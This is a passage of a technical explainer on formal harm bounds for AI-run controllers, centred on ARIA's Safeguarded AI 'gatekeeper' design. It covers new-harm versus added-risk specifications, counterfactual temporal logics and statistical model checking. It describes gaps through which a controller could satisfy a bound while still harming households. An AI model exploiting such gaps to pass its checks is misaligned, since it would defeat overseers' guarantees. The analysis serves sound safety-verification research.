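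Dawid and Senn also object that the pair of outcomes may not exist. In their view, it makes sense to speak of what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment only if the present state of the universe completely determines the future. The pair does exist in a world model with explicit background conditions, because the engineer can calculate both versions of a day. Their objection then becomes a doubt about whether anything in the real district corresponds to the model's pairing.

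### Who comes to harm

The households harmed under the AI system are of two kinds, those that would have come to harm anyway and those that would not. The households harmed under the baseline divide in the same way. The ones harmed under both policies cancel when we subtract, which leaves

P(H_AI) − P(H_0) = P(H_AI and not H_0) − P(H_0 and not H_AI)

In words, the added risk is the probability of new harm minus the probability of being spared. An added-risk bound limits this balance, and large amounts of new harm can hide in it. Take a district of 10,000 households in which the baseline would harm 200 on a certain day, and compare two controllers:

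| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed under the baseline | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, spared by the controller | 50 | 200 |
| Newly harmed | 0 | 150 |
| Harmed in total | 150 | 150 |
| Added risk | −0.5 points | −0.5 points |

Controller A spares 50 of the 200 households that doing nothing would harm, and it harms no others. Controller B protects all 200 but cuts off 150 others. Each leaves 150 households harmed, so they get the same score, and an added-risk bound must accept both or reject both.

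How bad this is depends on why those 150 households lose power. Gelman and Mikhaeil make a similar point with a medical version of their revolver example. One antidote to a deadly snakebite fails for the one-sixth of people who have a certain genetic condition, and another fails for the one-seventh who have a different, unrelated condition. The probabilities match those of the revolvers, but switching antidotes kills particular people whom the old one would have cured, and Gelman and Mikhaeil accept that extra caution may make sense there. Controller B could be like the revolvers or the antidotes. If its outages hit households at random each day, everyone's risk drops from 2.0% to 1.5%, and nobody has much reason to object in advance. If it cuts off the same 150 households every day, those households are harmed for the benefit of the rest.

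Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, raise the problem with the same example from Mueller and Pearl. The treatment saves 49% of men and kills a different 21%. Women have the same recovery rates as men, both with and without treatment, but the treatment harms none of them. An ordinary trial that compares average outcomes would miss this difference.

### Limits for each group

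A defender of the added-risk bound can apply it to each group separately. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024) analyzes the men in Mueller and Pearl's example this way. The example includes a trial and records of men who chose for themselves, 70% of whom chose the treatment. Together, the two sets of data show that the treatment lowers the probability of death by 70 percentage points among men who would choose it and raises it by 70 points among those who would not. The average is a reduction of 28 points, which does not show the harm to the second group. If a doctor knows what each man would choose, the decision is easy, because giving each man his choice leads to a 70% recovery rate, which is better than treating all of them or none.

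Sarvet and Stensrud also prove a general result: when a trial is combined with such records, the data show that some counterfactual harm occurred if and only if the same data show a higher average risk of death in at least one of the two groups. They therefore conclude that detecting harm never requires counterfactual reasoning.

For a district, the operator could require an added risk of at most zero for every street, or for every household. A controller that always cuts off the same 150 households would then fail. But the theorem is about detecting some harm, whereas a safety specification limits the amount. Harm can also be present when the data are too weak to show it. The groups have to be defined by something the operator can observe beforehand, so a controller that shifts outages between households within a group, or between one household's good and bad days, still meets the requirement.

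Smaller groups leave less room for this but need more data, since each group needs its own trial. If each group is one household under one fixed set of background conditions, harm is either certain or impossible under each policy, so the difference in risk can only be −1, 0 or 1. Forbidding a difference of 1 then forbids exactly the cases that a new-harm bound counts.

### A poor baseline

An added-risk bound also allows a bad system if the baseline is worse. Suppose that the baseline leaves the batteries idle and every switch where it was at midnight, and that it harms a household on 10% of days. An AI system that does so on 9% of days passes, even if the district's existing controller does so on only 2%. A company that wants approval therefore has a reason to propose a baseline that causes frequent harm. Sawant and Stensrud define harm relative to the existing standard of care, which may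 or may not be "no treatment", and an operator could likewise compare the AI system with the controller it would replace. Choosing between that baseline and doing nothing requires a separate argument.

Adding a 2% bound on total risk would reject the system with a 9% risk, whatever the baseline. But it would also bring back the problem with stormy days, when a fixed bound can reject a controller that lowers the risk. It wouldn't address redistribution either, because Controllers A and B harm the same number of households in total.

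### An ambiguity in ARIA's wording

In the ARIA programme's 2026 thesis, Ammann gives an example of a specification that caps the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". She doesn't give a formula, and the phrase has two natural readings. "Relative to" suggests subtracting the risk of doing nothing, as in "relative to last year", which gives an added-risk bound. "Counterfactual" suggests checking whether each harm would have happened anyway, which gives a new-harm bound.

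With a ceiling of one in ten thousand, Controller A passes on both readings. Controller B passes on the first, because its added risk is −0.5 percentage points, but fails on the second, because its probability of new harm is 1.5%, or 150 times the ceiling. Two engineers could therefore each prove that their controller meets the specification as worded, even though one of the controllers could cut off 150 households that would have kept their power if it had done nothing.

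## Bounding harm to people who would otherwise have been spared

The programme's first thesis does not have this ambiguity, because Dalrymple wrote the condition out as a formula, and the formula is a new-harm bound:

E_ω∼Ω ( ∃v:V  Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ) < 10⁻⁴

In words, there is less than a one in ten thousand chance that somebody comes to harm under the AI controller but would have escaped harm, under the same background conditions, if the controller had done nothing. Dalrymple gives this as an example of what a specification "might require", so the threshold is only illustrative.

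| Part of the formula | Meaning | In the district |
|---|---|---|
| ω∼Ω | Background conditions, drawn from their probability distribution | One day's weather and chance faults |
| S ↦ AIController | The AI system's policy fills the slot S that the world model keeps for a controller | The AI system runs the supply |
| S ↦ DoNothing | The baseline fills the same slot | The baseline runs the supply |
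| Harmed(v) | The harm predicate, true or false of a whole trajectory | Household v spends more than four hours without power |
| ∃v:V | At least one member v of the population V | Some household in the district |
| ∧ ¬ | And not | Harm under the first policy and none under the second |
| E( … ) < 10⁻⁴ | The average of a condition that counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, which is its probability | New harm on fewer than one day in 10,000 |

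Both trajectories share ω, so ω has to include any randomness the policies use. Suppose that in a shortage both policies disconnect one of a hundred streets at random. If the random choice is part of ω, they pick the same street and there is no new harm. If each policy makes its own draw, there is a 99% chance that they pick different streets and so cause new harm, even though the two policies are the same.

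The formula has no time limit of its own. It covers the length of the trajectory, so the threshold means little unless that length is given. The formula allows new harm about once in 27 years if trajectories last one day, and once in 10,000 years if they last one year.

### The case for counting only new harm

The bound matches a common moral idea that you wrong people by leaving them worse off. Philosophers have a precise version of this idea, the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms someone if and only if she would have been better off overall had nobody performed it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes this as the most widely accepted definition of harm.

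A family has no complaint against the AI system if a storm cuts off their power and they would have lost it anyway, but they do if the system disconnects them to keep their neighbours' lights on. The benefit to the neighbours does not answer that complaint. The new-harm bound reflects this by never subtracting the people spared from the people harmed, so it rejects Controller B.

For any one household, the three quantities stand in a fixed order:

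P(H_AI) − P(H_0) ≤ P(H_AI and not H_0) ≤ P(H_AI)

At the same threshold, a new-harm bound is stricter than an added-risk bound and more lenient than a total-risk bound. A controller that meets Dalrymple's formula cannot raise any household's risk above the baseline by 10⁻⁴ or more, so a regulator who adopts the formula does not need a separate added-risk bound at that threshold.

### Harm as a cost to weigh

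Richens, Beard and Thompson turn the same idea into a quantity that a machine can minimise. Their opening example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so an added-risk bound does not distinguish between them. But Treatment 1 kills nobody, while half of the patients killed by Treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered untreated.

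Their definition needs a utility U, which measures how well off the person is, and a default action for the comparison. The harm of an action, given the circumstances and the outcome, is

h = E[ max(0, U under the default action − U under the action taken) ]

The maximum replaces every negative value with zero, so cases in which the action helped cannot offset cases in which it hurt. Averaging h over the possible outcomes gives the expected harm. Benefit is defined the same way with the signs reversed, and expected benefit minus expected harm provably equals the change in expected utility. If a household has utility 0 when it suffers harm and 1 otherwise, and the default is to do nothing, its expected harm is exactly P(H_AI and not H_0).

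An agent that maximises expected utility will accept any amount of extra harm in exchange for an equal amount of extra benefit. To prevent this, Richens, Beard and Thompson have the agent maximise U − λh, where h is harm and λ is the agent's degree of harm aversion. Compared with no treatment, Treatment 1 then scores 0.3 and Treatment 2 scores 0.4 − 0.1 × (1 + λ). The two tie at λ = 0, and any positive λ favours Treatment 1. Above λ = 3, the agent would rather leave a patient untreated than give Treatment 2. (A λ of 2 gives harm three times the weight of benefit, as in the rule that Dawid and Senn criticise.) A hard limit of 10⁻⁴ on new harm would instead forbid Treatment 2 no matter how many patients it would cure.

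Penalising variation in outcomes is a simpler objective, but it does not produce the same caution as penalising harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson illustrate the difference with an investor, Alice, whose AI assistant can scale her investment up or down, cancel it, or make a clever trade that adds $10 to her return for certain. Whatever the size of the penalty, an assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade. It shrinks or cancels the investment, because the penalty counts ordinary market losses as if the assistant had caused them. A harm-averse assistant that takes Alice's original investment as the default never lowers her expected return.

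They call an objective factual if an agent can compute it from the circumstances, the action and the outcome, without considering what would have happened otherwise. An action is strictly harmful, in their terms, if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. They prove that for any factual objective, the environment can change so that an agent pursuing the objective takes strictly harmful actions, even if it retrains after the change. The proof assumes that the person's utility depends to some degree on the outcome. An agent that maximises U − λh with a positive λ never takes strictly harmful actions in any environment.

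The two treatments show how this can happen. Suppose a factual objective favours Treatment 1, and the drugs then swap mechanisms, so that Treatment 1 now cures 80% and kills 20%. Both recovery rates are still 80%, so nothing the objective depends on has changed. The agent goes on choosing Treatment 1, which now kills people. (An objective that always selects the default action escapes the problem, since by definition the default does no harm.)

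The theorem shows only that a damaging change exists, and that change may be unlikely in practice. But the agent could have avoided the resulting harm without losing any expected utility. Even someone who thinks that only the number of recoveries matters has no reason to prefer the treatment that kills.

Their drug-dose study suggests that avoiding harm can be cheap when it isn't free. They used a model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, which predicts how much a daily dose reduces the severity of symptoms and allows for variation in the response. The model comes from a meta-analysis of randomised trials. The default was a dose of zero, so harm meant ending up with worse symptoms than without the drug. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the curve, the average effect hardly changes with the dose, but expected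 harm rises steeply:

| Reduction in expected harm from a lower dose | Loss of average effect |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 2.0% |

These results come from a model, since no trial can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. The utility covers only symptoms, not side effects. Richens, Beard and Thompson then changed the model so that untreated patients varied more and higher doses reduced the variation. Penalising variance had led to safer doses before the change, but now led to a dose that was both less effective and more harmful than the one with the best average effect.

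### Controllers that do nothing, and rescues that don't count

A controller that copies the baseline always meets Dalrymple's formula. The two trajectories are identical for every ω, so no household is harmed in one but not the other, and the probability of new harm is zero. This is true even if the baseline leaves the whole district without power every day.

The formula therefore needs a separate performance requirement, and Dalrymple planned for one. His thesis calls for specifications of task success as well as safety. It also set the programme the goal of training, in simulation, a controller that has verified safety bounds and outperforms uncertified controllers. In the district, the performance requirement could be that each household's risk falls by at least 0.4 percentage points. That is an added-risk bound with a negative δ, so a regulator might well use both kinds of bound together.

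Even with a performance requirement, rescues cannot make up for new harm. In the district of 10,000 households, the baseline harms 200 a day. Suppose a controller spares all 200 every day but newly harms one household on one day in a thousand. Over 10,000 days, it prevents two million household-days of harm and causes ten. Its probability of new harm is 10⁻³, ten times the ceiling, so it fails, even though the residents would very likely want it.

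If the regulator responds by raising the limit, say to 10⁻², because the benefits are large, it is weighing benefits against harm and could do so more openly with a harm-averse utility. A stronger defense of the limit is that it directs engineers toward improvements that create no new victims, such as draining a battery at a better moment. A controller that spares 150 households this way may be preferable to one that spares 200 by sometimes harming a household that would otherwise have been spared. Whether engineers can find such improvements depends on the district.

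The formula also doesn't protect people who would have been harmed anyway. A household that would have lost power for five hours under the baseline can lose it for twenty under the AI system, and this does not count as new harm. In a shortage, training a controller to meet the bound therefore favors concentrating all the disconnections on households that the baseline would have cut off. Richens, Beard and Thompson's definition would count the extra fifteen hours if utility falls with every hour. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures both how often harm occurs (Harm Rate) and how much worse the outcome is (Harm Value), whereas Dalrymple's formula limits only frequency. An engineer could fix this by adding harm predicates for more than eight hours and more than twelve hours without power, each with its own limit.

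### "Some person" in a population of a million

The words "some person" make the bound very demanding in a large population. Write q_v for the probability that household v is newly harmed in a day. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities:

P(someone is newly harmed) ≤ q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N

If engineers have only a separate limit for each household, they must keep the sum of those limits below 10⁻⁴. With a million households, the average limit has to be below 10⁻¹⁰, which is one day of new harm per household in 27 million years. Badings and colleagues certified no limit stricter than 10⁻⁶, even on their systems with two state variables.

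The union bound is a worst case, and engineers who know which households lose power together may be able to allow a higher probability of harm per household. If a single fault cuts off either everyone or no one, a probability just below 10⁻⁴ for each household is enough. If the million households are harmed independently, the requirement stays at about 10⁻¹⁰. A realistic network is somewhere in between. For example, if the households live on 10,000 streets and each street always loses power as a whole, the average limit per street is 10⁻⁸.

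The formula places "some person" inside the probability, so it limits the chance that anyone at all is newly harmed. A specification could instead require q_v < 10⁻⁴ for each household separately, but this would be far weaker. Among a million households, it would allow an average of almost 100 newly harmed households a day.

Another odd consequence is that one victim counts as much as a million. Compare two controllers, each in a region of a million households that the baseline would have left unharmed:

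| | Controller C | Controller D |
|---|---|---|
| Days with new harm | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Households newly harmed on such a day | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Probability that someone is newly harmed | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Dalrymple's formula | Fail | Pass |
| Expected number newly harmed per day | 0.0002 | 50 |

Controller D causes 250,000 times as much new harm as Controller C, yet D passes and C fails. A limit on the expected number of newly harmed households, which is the sum of all the q_v, would rank them correctly. With a limit of 0.01 a day, C passes easily and D exceeds the limit by a factor of 5,000. A limit on the expected number is also easier to work with, because engineers can divide it into shares for each street that add up to the total, without knowing which households lose power together. They still need to know each q_v, which depends on the joint distribution of that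 household's outcomes under the two policies.

A limit on the expected number of people newly harmed also works better when a company divides up its territory, because the limit can scale with the population. With a ceiling on the probability that anyone is newly harmed, a company could split a region of a million households into a hundred districts and certify each one separately. Each district would get its own ceiling of 10⁻⁴, and the probability that someone in the region is newly harmed could approach 1%.

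Limiting the expected number of newly harmed households also leaves gaps. A limit of 0.01 a day would allow the same household to be harmed every hundred days, so each household needs its own cap as well. The limit also treats a thousand separate outages that each affect one household the same as a single outage that affects a thousand. A regulator who considers the large outage worse could apply the societal risk curve of Dalrymple and colleagues to new harm, limiting how often at least 1, at least 100 and at least 10,000 households are newly harmed. Dalrymple's formula is the first point on that curve.

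### Smaller specifications of the same kind

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) describes a way to limit new harm in a much simpler kind of system, software that helps people classify things by giving them a shortlist of possible answers to choose from. The software does harm when a person would have been right unaided but gets the answer wrong with the shortlist. The user sets a ceiling α on the frequency of such cases, and the method finds the software settings that keep the frequency at or below α.

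This works because of an assumption called counterfactual monotonicity, which is roughly that shortening the list never turns a right choice into a wrong one if the right answer stays on it. New harm can then occur only when the list omits a right answer that the person would have chosen, and the frequency of such cases can be measured from records of people working unaided. Under a weaker assumption about average success rates, the method controls an upper bound on harm instead. The setting also avoids two difficulties in the district example, because the baseline is obvious (no software) and each case involves one decision instead of a million people to protect at once.

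*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* handles policies that make many decisions, but it does so by penalizing harm, much as Richens, Beard and Thompson do. It estimates the counterfactual harm in each recorded case, lowers the recorded outcome accordingly, and trains a policy on the adjusted data. The resulting limit on the Harm Rate depends on a further mathematical condition, so it is weaker than a bound the user can set directly.

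Other recent work measures harm against inaction regardless of who is harmed. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) considers an AI system whose published predictions might help bring about a harmful event. A guardrail withholds a prediction if publishing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the event's log-odds by a set amount or more. (The log-odds of an event with probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) A second threshold limits the total increase over a whole trajectory, compared with never making a prediction. Both thresholds compare the probability of one event under two policies, so they belong with the added-risk bounds. For rare events, they act much like limits on the ratio of the two risks. The paper explicitly assumes that withholding a prediction is the cautious option.

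### What became of ARIA's programme

Dalrymple's formula was part of a plan for a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check the actions of other AI systems. Dalrymple wanted to adapt leading AI models to help experts write world models and specifications, to search for proofs that a controller meets its specification, and to train controllers in a form that makes such proofs possible. In one version of the design, a verifier confirms before each action that a backup controller could very probably still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, since the previous check confirmed that it could very probably reach a safe state from there.

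ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2*, a revision from August 2024, kept the example of someone who would have escaped harm if the AI had done nothing. It added references to work on quantifying harm by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and colleagues, and to a decision theory based on regret. It also directed safety specifications during the programme towards harm that comes from within the system, which is close to the idea behind a new-harm bound.

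ARIA planned to give the machine learning strand's full £18 million to a single non-profit organisation. According to ARIA's programme page, a first phase funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, and ARIA's call for the second phase followed in June 2025. ARIA cancelled the strand before choosing a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple says that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would soon arrive without it, and that he would probably have selected no team. He mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who suggested stopping the strand immediately.

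Dalrymple has since become the programme's technical advisor, and Nora Ammann has taken over as director. In the thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that the £18 million went to the programme's tools for modelling and proof. She adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Its first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA is inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, working in eight-week cycles while a separate partner tries to break the results.

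The new thesis keeps only the ambiguous phrase about a do-nothing counterfactual from Dalrymple's formula. Ammann also replaces Dalrymple's "someone being harmed" with "a harmful outcome", which removes the reference to particular people. The first projects may never require settling which bound Ammann meant, because a proof that software always keeps intruders out needs neither a probability nor a baseline. The question will arise again with controllers for energy and transport, which Ammann wants to take on as the tools mature. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

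## Writing and checking the comparison in temporal logic

Before a machine can check a bound, someone has to write it in a formal language. PCTL is enough for a bound on total risk. But a PCTL formula contains no reference to a policy, because the model checker evaluates the formula on a Markov chain with the policy already built in. The formula therefore can't refer to a second policy, so it can't express P(H_AI) − P(H_0) or P(H_AI and not H_0).

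This hardly matters for an added-risk bound, because an engineer can have PRISM compute the probability of harm in the AI system's chain and in the baseline's chain, then subtract the second from the first. Subtraction doesn't work for a new-harm bound, since Controllers A and B had the same probability of harm but very different probabilities of new harm.

### A temporal logic with interventions

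Kazemi, Lally and Paoletti (2025), in *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, propose a language called PCFTL, for probabilistic counterfactual temporal logic. It extends PCTL*, a relative of PCTL with fewer restrictions on how temporal operators combine. Its main operator has this form:

I@t . P≥p [ φ ]

Here I is an intervention, usually a swap of one policy for another, and t is how many steps ago the swap takes effect. The formula is true if φ would have had a probability of at least p had the swap happened t steps ago, with the time limits in φ counted from the swap. Different choices of I and t give three kinds of claim:

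| Steps back | Intervention | Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | None | Ordinary | The household will probably keep its power today |
| t = 0 | Swap policies | Interventional | It will probably keep its power if the baseline takes over now |
| t > 0 | Swap policies | Counterfactual | It would probably have kept its power if the baseline had taken over at midnight |

Another operator, Δ, stands for the difference between the probabilities of φ under two interventions. With it, an added-risk bound fits in one formula (in slightly simplified notation):

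Δ@0(AI, baseline) . P≤δ [ F≤1440 minutes_without_power > 240 ]

Both operators also have versions that limit an expected reward instead of a probability.

A PCFTL formula is true or false of an observed path, rather than of a state as in PCTL. For ordinary and interventional claims, only the last state of the path matters, because the future of a Markov model depends only on its current state. Counterfactual claims also need the earlier states, which contain evidence about how random events turned out. Because each formula applies to a particular path, PCFTL cannot directly state an average over several possible starting states. An engineer can get round this by adding an artificial first state from which the model moves at random to one of the real starting states.

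Formulas can combine these claims. Kazemi and Paoletti (2022), in an earlier version of the work, describe a "regret monitor", which is true if an alternative policy would have reached the required level of safety whenever the present policy failed to:

∅@t . P<p [ G≤k safe ] ⇒ I@t . P≥p [ G≤k safe ]

The symbol ∅ means that there is no intervention.

The time limit in φ may also run past the end of the observed path. Suppose the path covers midnight to noon and φ concerns the whole day. The counterfactual version then reuses the actual chance events up to noon and draws new random ones afterwards. Kazemi and colleagues show why this matters with a vehicle that has to avoid an obstacle. The vehicle has hit nothing so far on either its actual or its counterfactual path, so the two policies look equally safe in a comparison that stops at the present, even if one has put the vehicle on course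 for a collision.

### Abduction, action and prediction

In the example of the robot in the forbidden corner, the engineer used the three steps of a counterfactual calculation. She worked out the noise from the observed run (abduction), replaced the policy (action), and recalculated the run with the same noise (prediction). She found the noise exactly by subtraction. A Markov decision process specifies only the probabilities of the next state, so she would first have to add noise that reproduces them.

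Kazemi and colleagues add it with what they call a Gumbel-max encoding. Each possible next state gets a score, which is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. The state with the highest score comes next. Using this distribution means that each state is chosen with exactly its original probability.

Their example is a light with an unreliable switch. Pressing the switch changes the light with probability 0.9. If nobody presses it, the light changes by itself with probability 0.1. Suppose the light was on, nobody pressed the switch, and the light went off. Would it have gone off if someone had pressed the switch?

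1. Abduction: draw many pairs of random numbers, one for "on" and one for "off", and discard every pair with which the light would have stayed on. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, 10.9% turned the light off, close to the expected 10%. In each of these, the number for "off" exceeded the number for "on" by more than log 9, or about 2.2.
2. Action: replace "leave the switch alone" with "press the switch".
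3. Prediction: recalculate the scores with the pairs that remain. Pressing the switch makes "off" more probable and "on" less probable, so "off" still has the higher score in every pair.

The light would therefore have gone off with probability 1, compared with 0.9 for a press on a new occasion. If the light had stayed on, as it usually does, the same method gives a probability of 8/9 that pressing the switch would have turned it off. Weighting the two answers by how often each case occurs gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.9, so the counterfactual answers agree with the ordinary probability on average. Other encodings would also agree with it on average, but they can give different answers in a single case.

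### Checking the formulas by sampling

Kazemi and colleagues show that an exact procedure for checking PCFTL exists, but leave its development to future work. Their program uses statistical model checking, which simulates trajectories until there is enough evidence that a formula is true or false.

The test dates from the 1940s. In the experiments, the formula requires a success probability of at least 0.9, with a margin of 0.02 either way, so the test decides between a probability of at least 0.92 and one of at most 0.88. It keeps a running ratio that starts at 1. Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.88/0.92, or about 0.96, and each failure multiplies it by 0.12/0.08, or 1.5. The test stops and returns "true" when the ratio falls to 0.21, or "false" when it rises to 16. Seven failures in a row from the start are enough for "false", and 36 successes in a row from the start are enough for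 "true".

Those stopping points depend on the error rates the user accepts. Kazemi and colleagues accepted a 5% chance of rejecting a good policy and a 20% chance of approving a bad one. This is fine for a demonstration, but a regulator would want the second figure to be far lower. The method can handle strict limits. If no simulated run contains harm, the test needs about 46,000 runs to distinguish a harm probability of 0.5 in 10,000 from one of 1.5 in 10,000 with a 1% chance of wrongly approving the system. The result is still a statistical judgement rather than a proof, however small the chance of error.

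Estimating the probability takes many more runs than testing it against a limit. Under the general formula that Kazemi and colleagues give, estimating it to within 0.0001 with 95% confidence requires about 180 million runs. Estimating the difference between two policies requires four times as many pairs of runs, because each pair can give −1, 0 or 1, while a single run gives only 0 or 1. They add that the formula often overestimates the number of runs needed.

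### Experiments in grid worlds

In the first experiment, an agent on a four-by-four grid had to reach a goal within ten steps without entering an unsafe region. Each move had a 0.1 probability of taking it somewhere other than where the policy intended. Kazemi and colleagues compared the best possible policy with one they had deliberately made less safe. They recorded 100 paths under the less safe policy, worked out how each would have gone under the best one using 20 draws of the noise, and repeated this 1,000 times. The counterfactual success rates were clearly higher than the actual ones, though they were lower when the best policy took over one step late than when it was used from the start.

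The second experiment used MiniGrid, a collection of small two-dimensional worlds for training AI agents. On grids of six by six squares, the agent had 50 steps to complete one of four tasks:

- Empty: walk to the goal.
- DoorKey: find a key, unlock a door and reach the goal.
- GoToDoor: go to the door of a given colour.
- Fetch: pick up an object and carry it to the goal.

For each task they trained one neural network for ten million steps and another for only 200. They then checked whether the well-trained policy succeeded with a probability of at least 0.9, whether the barely trained one would have done so on the same paths, and whether switching to it would have raised the probability of success. The switch took place either at the start or after ten steps. Kazemi and Paoletti report these answers, with the number of simulated runs behind each in brackets:

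| Task | Trained policy succeeds | Other policy would have, from the start | Other policy would have, after 10 steps | Switch helps, from the start | Switch helps, after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | True (75) | False (25) | False (25) | False (50) | False (75) |
| DoorKey | True (125) | False (25) | False (25) | False (50) | False (50) |
| GoToDoor | True (125) | False (25) | False (25) | False (50) | False (100) |
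| Fetch | True (75) | False (25) | False (50) | False (75) | False (75) |

It is encouraging that the checker works with neural networks and needs few runs, but the questions tested were easy, since a network trained for only 200 steps would be expected to fail. None of the experiments involved a rare harm or two policies of similar quality, and a bound on new harm would usually involve both.

### From one observed day to all possible days

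A PCFTL counterfactual looks back at a day that has already happened. The new-harm bound is a limit on days that have not happened yet. The two are connected by a sum over every trajectory τ in which the household comes to harm under the AI system:

P(H_AI and not H_0) = Σ P(τ) × P(the baseline would have avoided harm, given τ)

Suppose the household comes to harm under the AI system in two ways. On 1.0% of days a storm brings down the lines, and the baseline would have avoided harm on 20% of those days. On 0.5% of days the system drains a battery too early, and the baseline would have avoided harm on 80% of those days. The probability of new harm is then 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.005 × 0.8, or 0.6%.

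PCFTL can express each factor separately. P(τ) is an ordinary probability, and the other factor is a counterfactual one with the swap at midnight. But the language has no operator that multiplies the factors and adds up the products. The nearest thing is a formula inside another formula:

P≤p [ F=1440 ( harmed ∧ I@1440 . P≥q [ G≤1440 not harmed ] ) ]

F=1440 means "at step 1,440 exactly", the end of the day. The formula requires a probability of at most p that the day ends with the household harmed and with a chance of at least q that it would have been unharmed under the baseline. The bound should limit the 0.6% figure, but this formula counts each harmful day either fully or not at all. With q at 0.5, only the battery days count and the total is 0.5%. With q at 0.1, the storm days also count and the total is 1.5%.

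The formula gives the right answer when the noise can be recovered exactly, as with the robot, because it is then certain whether the baseline would have avoided the harm. An engineer could also compute every counterfactual probability beforehand, store each one in the model as a reward for the day, and use PCFTL to limit the expected reward, but the comparison would then be part of the model rather than the formula.

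Checking the nested formula is also hard. Kazemi and colleagues exclude nested formulas from their sampling program because the number of runs grows exponentially with the depth of nesting. Their exact procedure has to store every state since the earliest intervention. With n possible states and a day of 1,440 steps, there can be as many as n¹⁴⁴⁰ different histories.

Yet their program already generates nearly everything a new-harm bound needs. To estimate the difference between two policies, it repeatedly draws noise, calculates a trajectory under each policy with that same noise, and records 1 if φ holds only under the first policy, −1 if it holds only under the second, and 0 otherwise. If φ is harm and the AI system's policy comes first, each 1 is a case of new harm and each −1 is a household spared. The average estimates the added risk. The share of 1s estimates the probability of new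 harm, so the program would only have to count them.

Kazemi and colleagues pair the runs for a different reason. Paired differences vary less, so they give a more accurate estimate. Pairing cuts the number of runs needed for Controller A by a factor of about seven, but it makes the estimate for Controller B very slightly worse, because Controller B never harms the same household as the baseline. Kazemi and colleagues' test for differences also doesn't work when every pair gives zero, so they first run a separate test for policies that always have the same outcome. If the probability of harm is one in ten thousand, two quite different policies could give zero for thousands of pairs in a row.

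### Logics that compare several runs

Computer security researchers have developed another way to compare policies. Many security requirements concern several runs of a program at once, and researchers call these hyperproperties. For example, someone who sees only a program's public outputs should not be able to learn anything about its secret inputs, and checking this means comparing runs with different secrets.

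HyperPCTL extends PCTL so that one formula can compare probabilities from different starting states, and later versions can also compare different policies. In this notation, with σ₁ for the AI system's policy and σ₀ for the baseline, the added-risk bound is:

P( F≤k harm under σ₁ ) − P( F≤k harm under σ₀ ) ≤ δ

Kazemi and colleagues point out that their Δ formula translates into this form when t is zero, but they add that these logics do not support counterfactuals. The copies of the system run independently, each with its own chance events, so even a policy with a 2% risk of harm that is compared with an identical policy would appear to cause new harm with a probability of about 2%.

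*Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (Carelli and Finkbeiner, 2026) comes closer to what a new-harm bound needs. Carelli and Finkbeiner note that HyperPCTL cannot refer to conditional probabilities, and they introduce a logic, DTL, that can condition on everything that happens to one part of a system over an entire run. Any single infinite run usually has probability zero, so the textbook definition of conditional probability would divide by zero. DTL avoids this by using a more general definition, called disintegration. One of their examples states that, with probability greater than 0.1, the environment behaves in a way such that the system then misbehaves with probability greater than 0.4.

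It looks possible to write a new-harm bound in this style. The environment's behaviour would have to include all the background conditions ω, and a coin toss at the start of the model would decide which policy runs. The formula would then limit the probability of environment behaviour under which harm occurs if the AI system runs but not if the baseline runs.

Whether a computer could check the formula is another matter. Carelli and Finkbeiner prove that checking DTL is undecidable in general, which means that no program can give the right answer for every model and formula. They identify two restricted versions that a program can check:

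- The linear version allows a formula to compare a probability with 1 or to state that two probabilities are equal. Checking takes polynomial time.
- The qualitative version allows comparisons with 0 and 1 only. The time needed can grow as a tower of exponentials, whose height depends on how deeply the formula alternates between "almost every run" and "some runs". A tower of three 2s with a 3 at the very top, 2^(2^(2^3)), is already about 10⁷⁷.

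A limit of 10⁻⁴ fits neither version. A requirement that new harm have probability zero would seem to fit the qualitative one.

Older logics of this family have similar problems. *Decentralized Planning Using Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2025) reports that checking is undecidable for HyperPCTL and for two related logics, PHL and PHyperLTL. For PHyperLTL, it proves that checking is undecidable even for formulas with a single condition on a probability. The proof uses a formula to express a known undecidable problem, which is whether some fixed sequence of actions, chosen without looking at the state, reaches a goal with more than a given probability.

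An added-risk bound compares two policies that already exist, so checking it doesn't require the search through infinitely many policies that the undecidable problems involve. In a finite model, backward recursion gives the probability of harm under each policy, and subtracting one from the other gives the added risk. For problems that do require a search, researchers are looking for restricted logics that computers can handle. *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability (Extended Version)* (2025) deals with comparisons, including added-risk bounds, between probabilities of reaching given states, and *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (2026) has the same aim.

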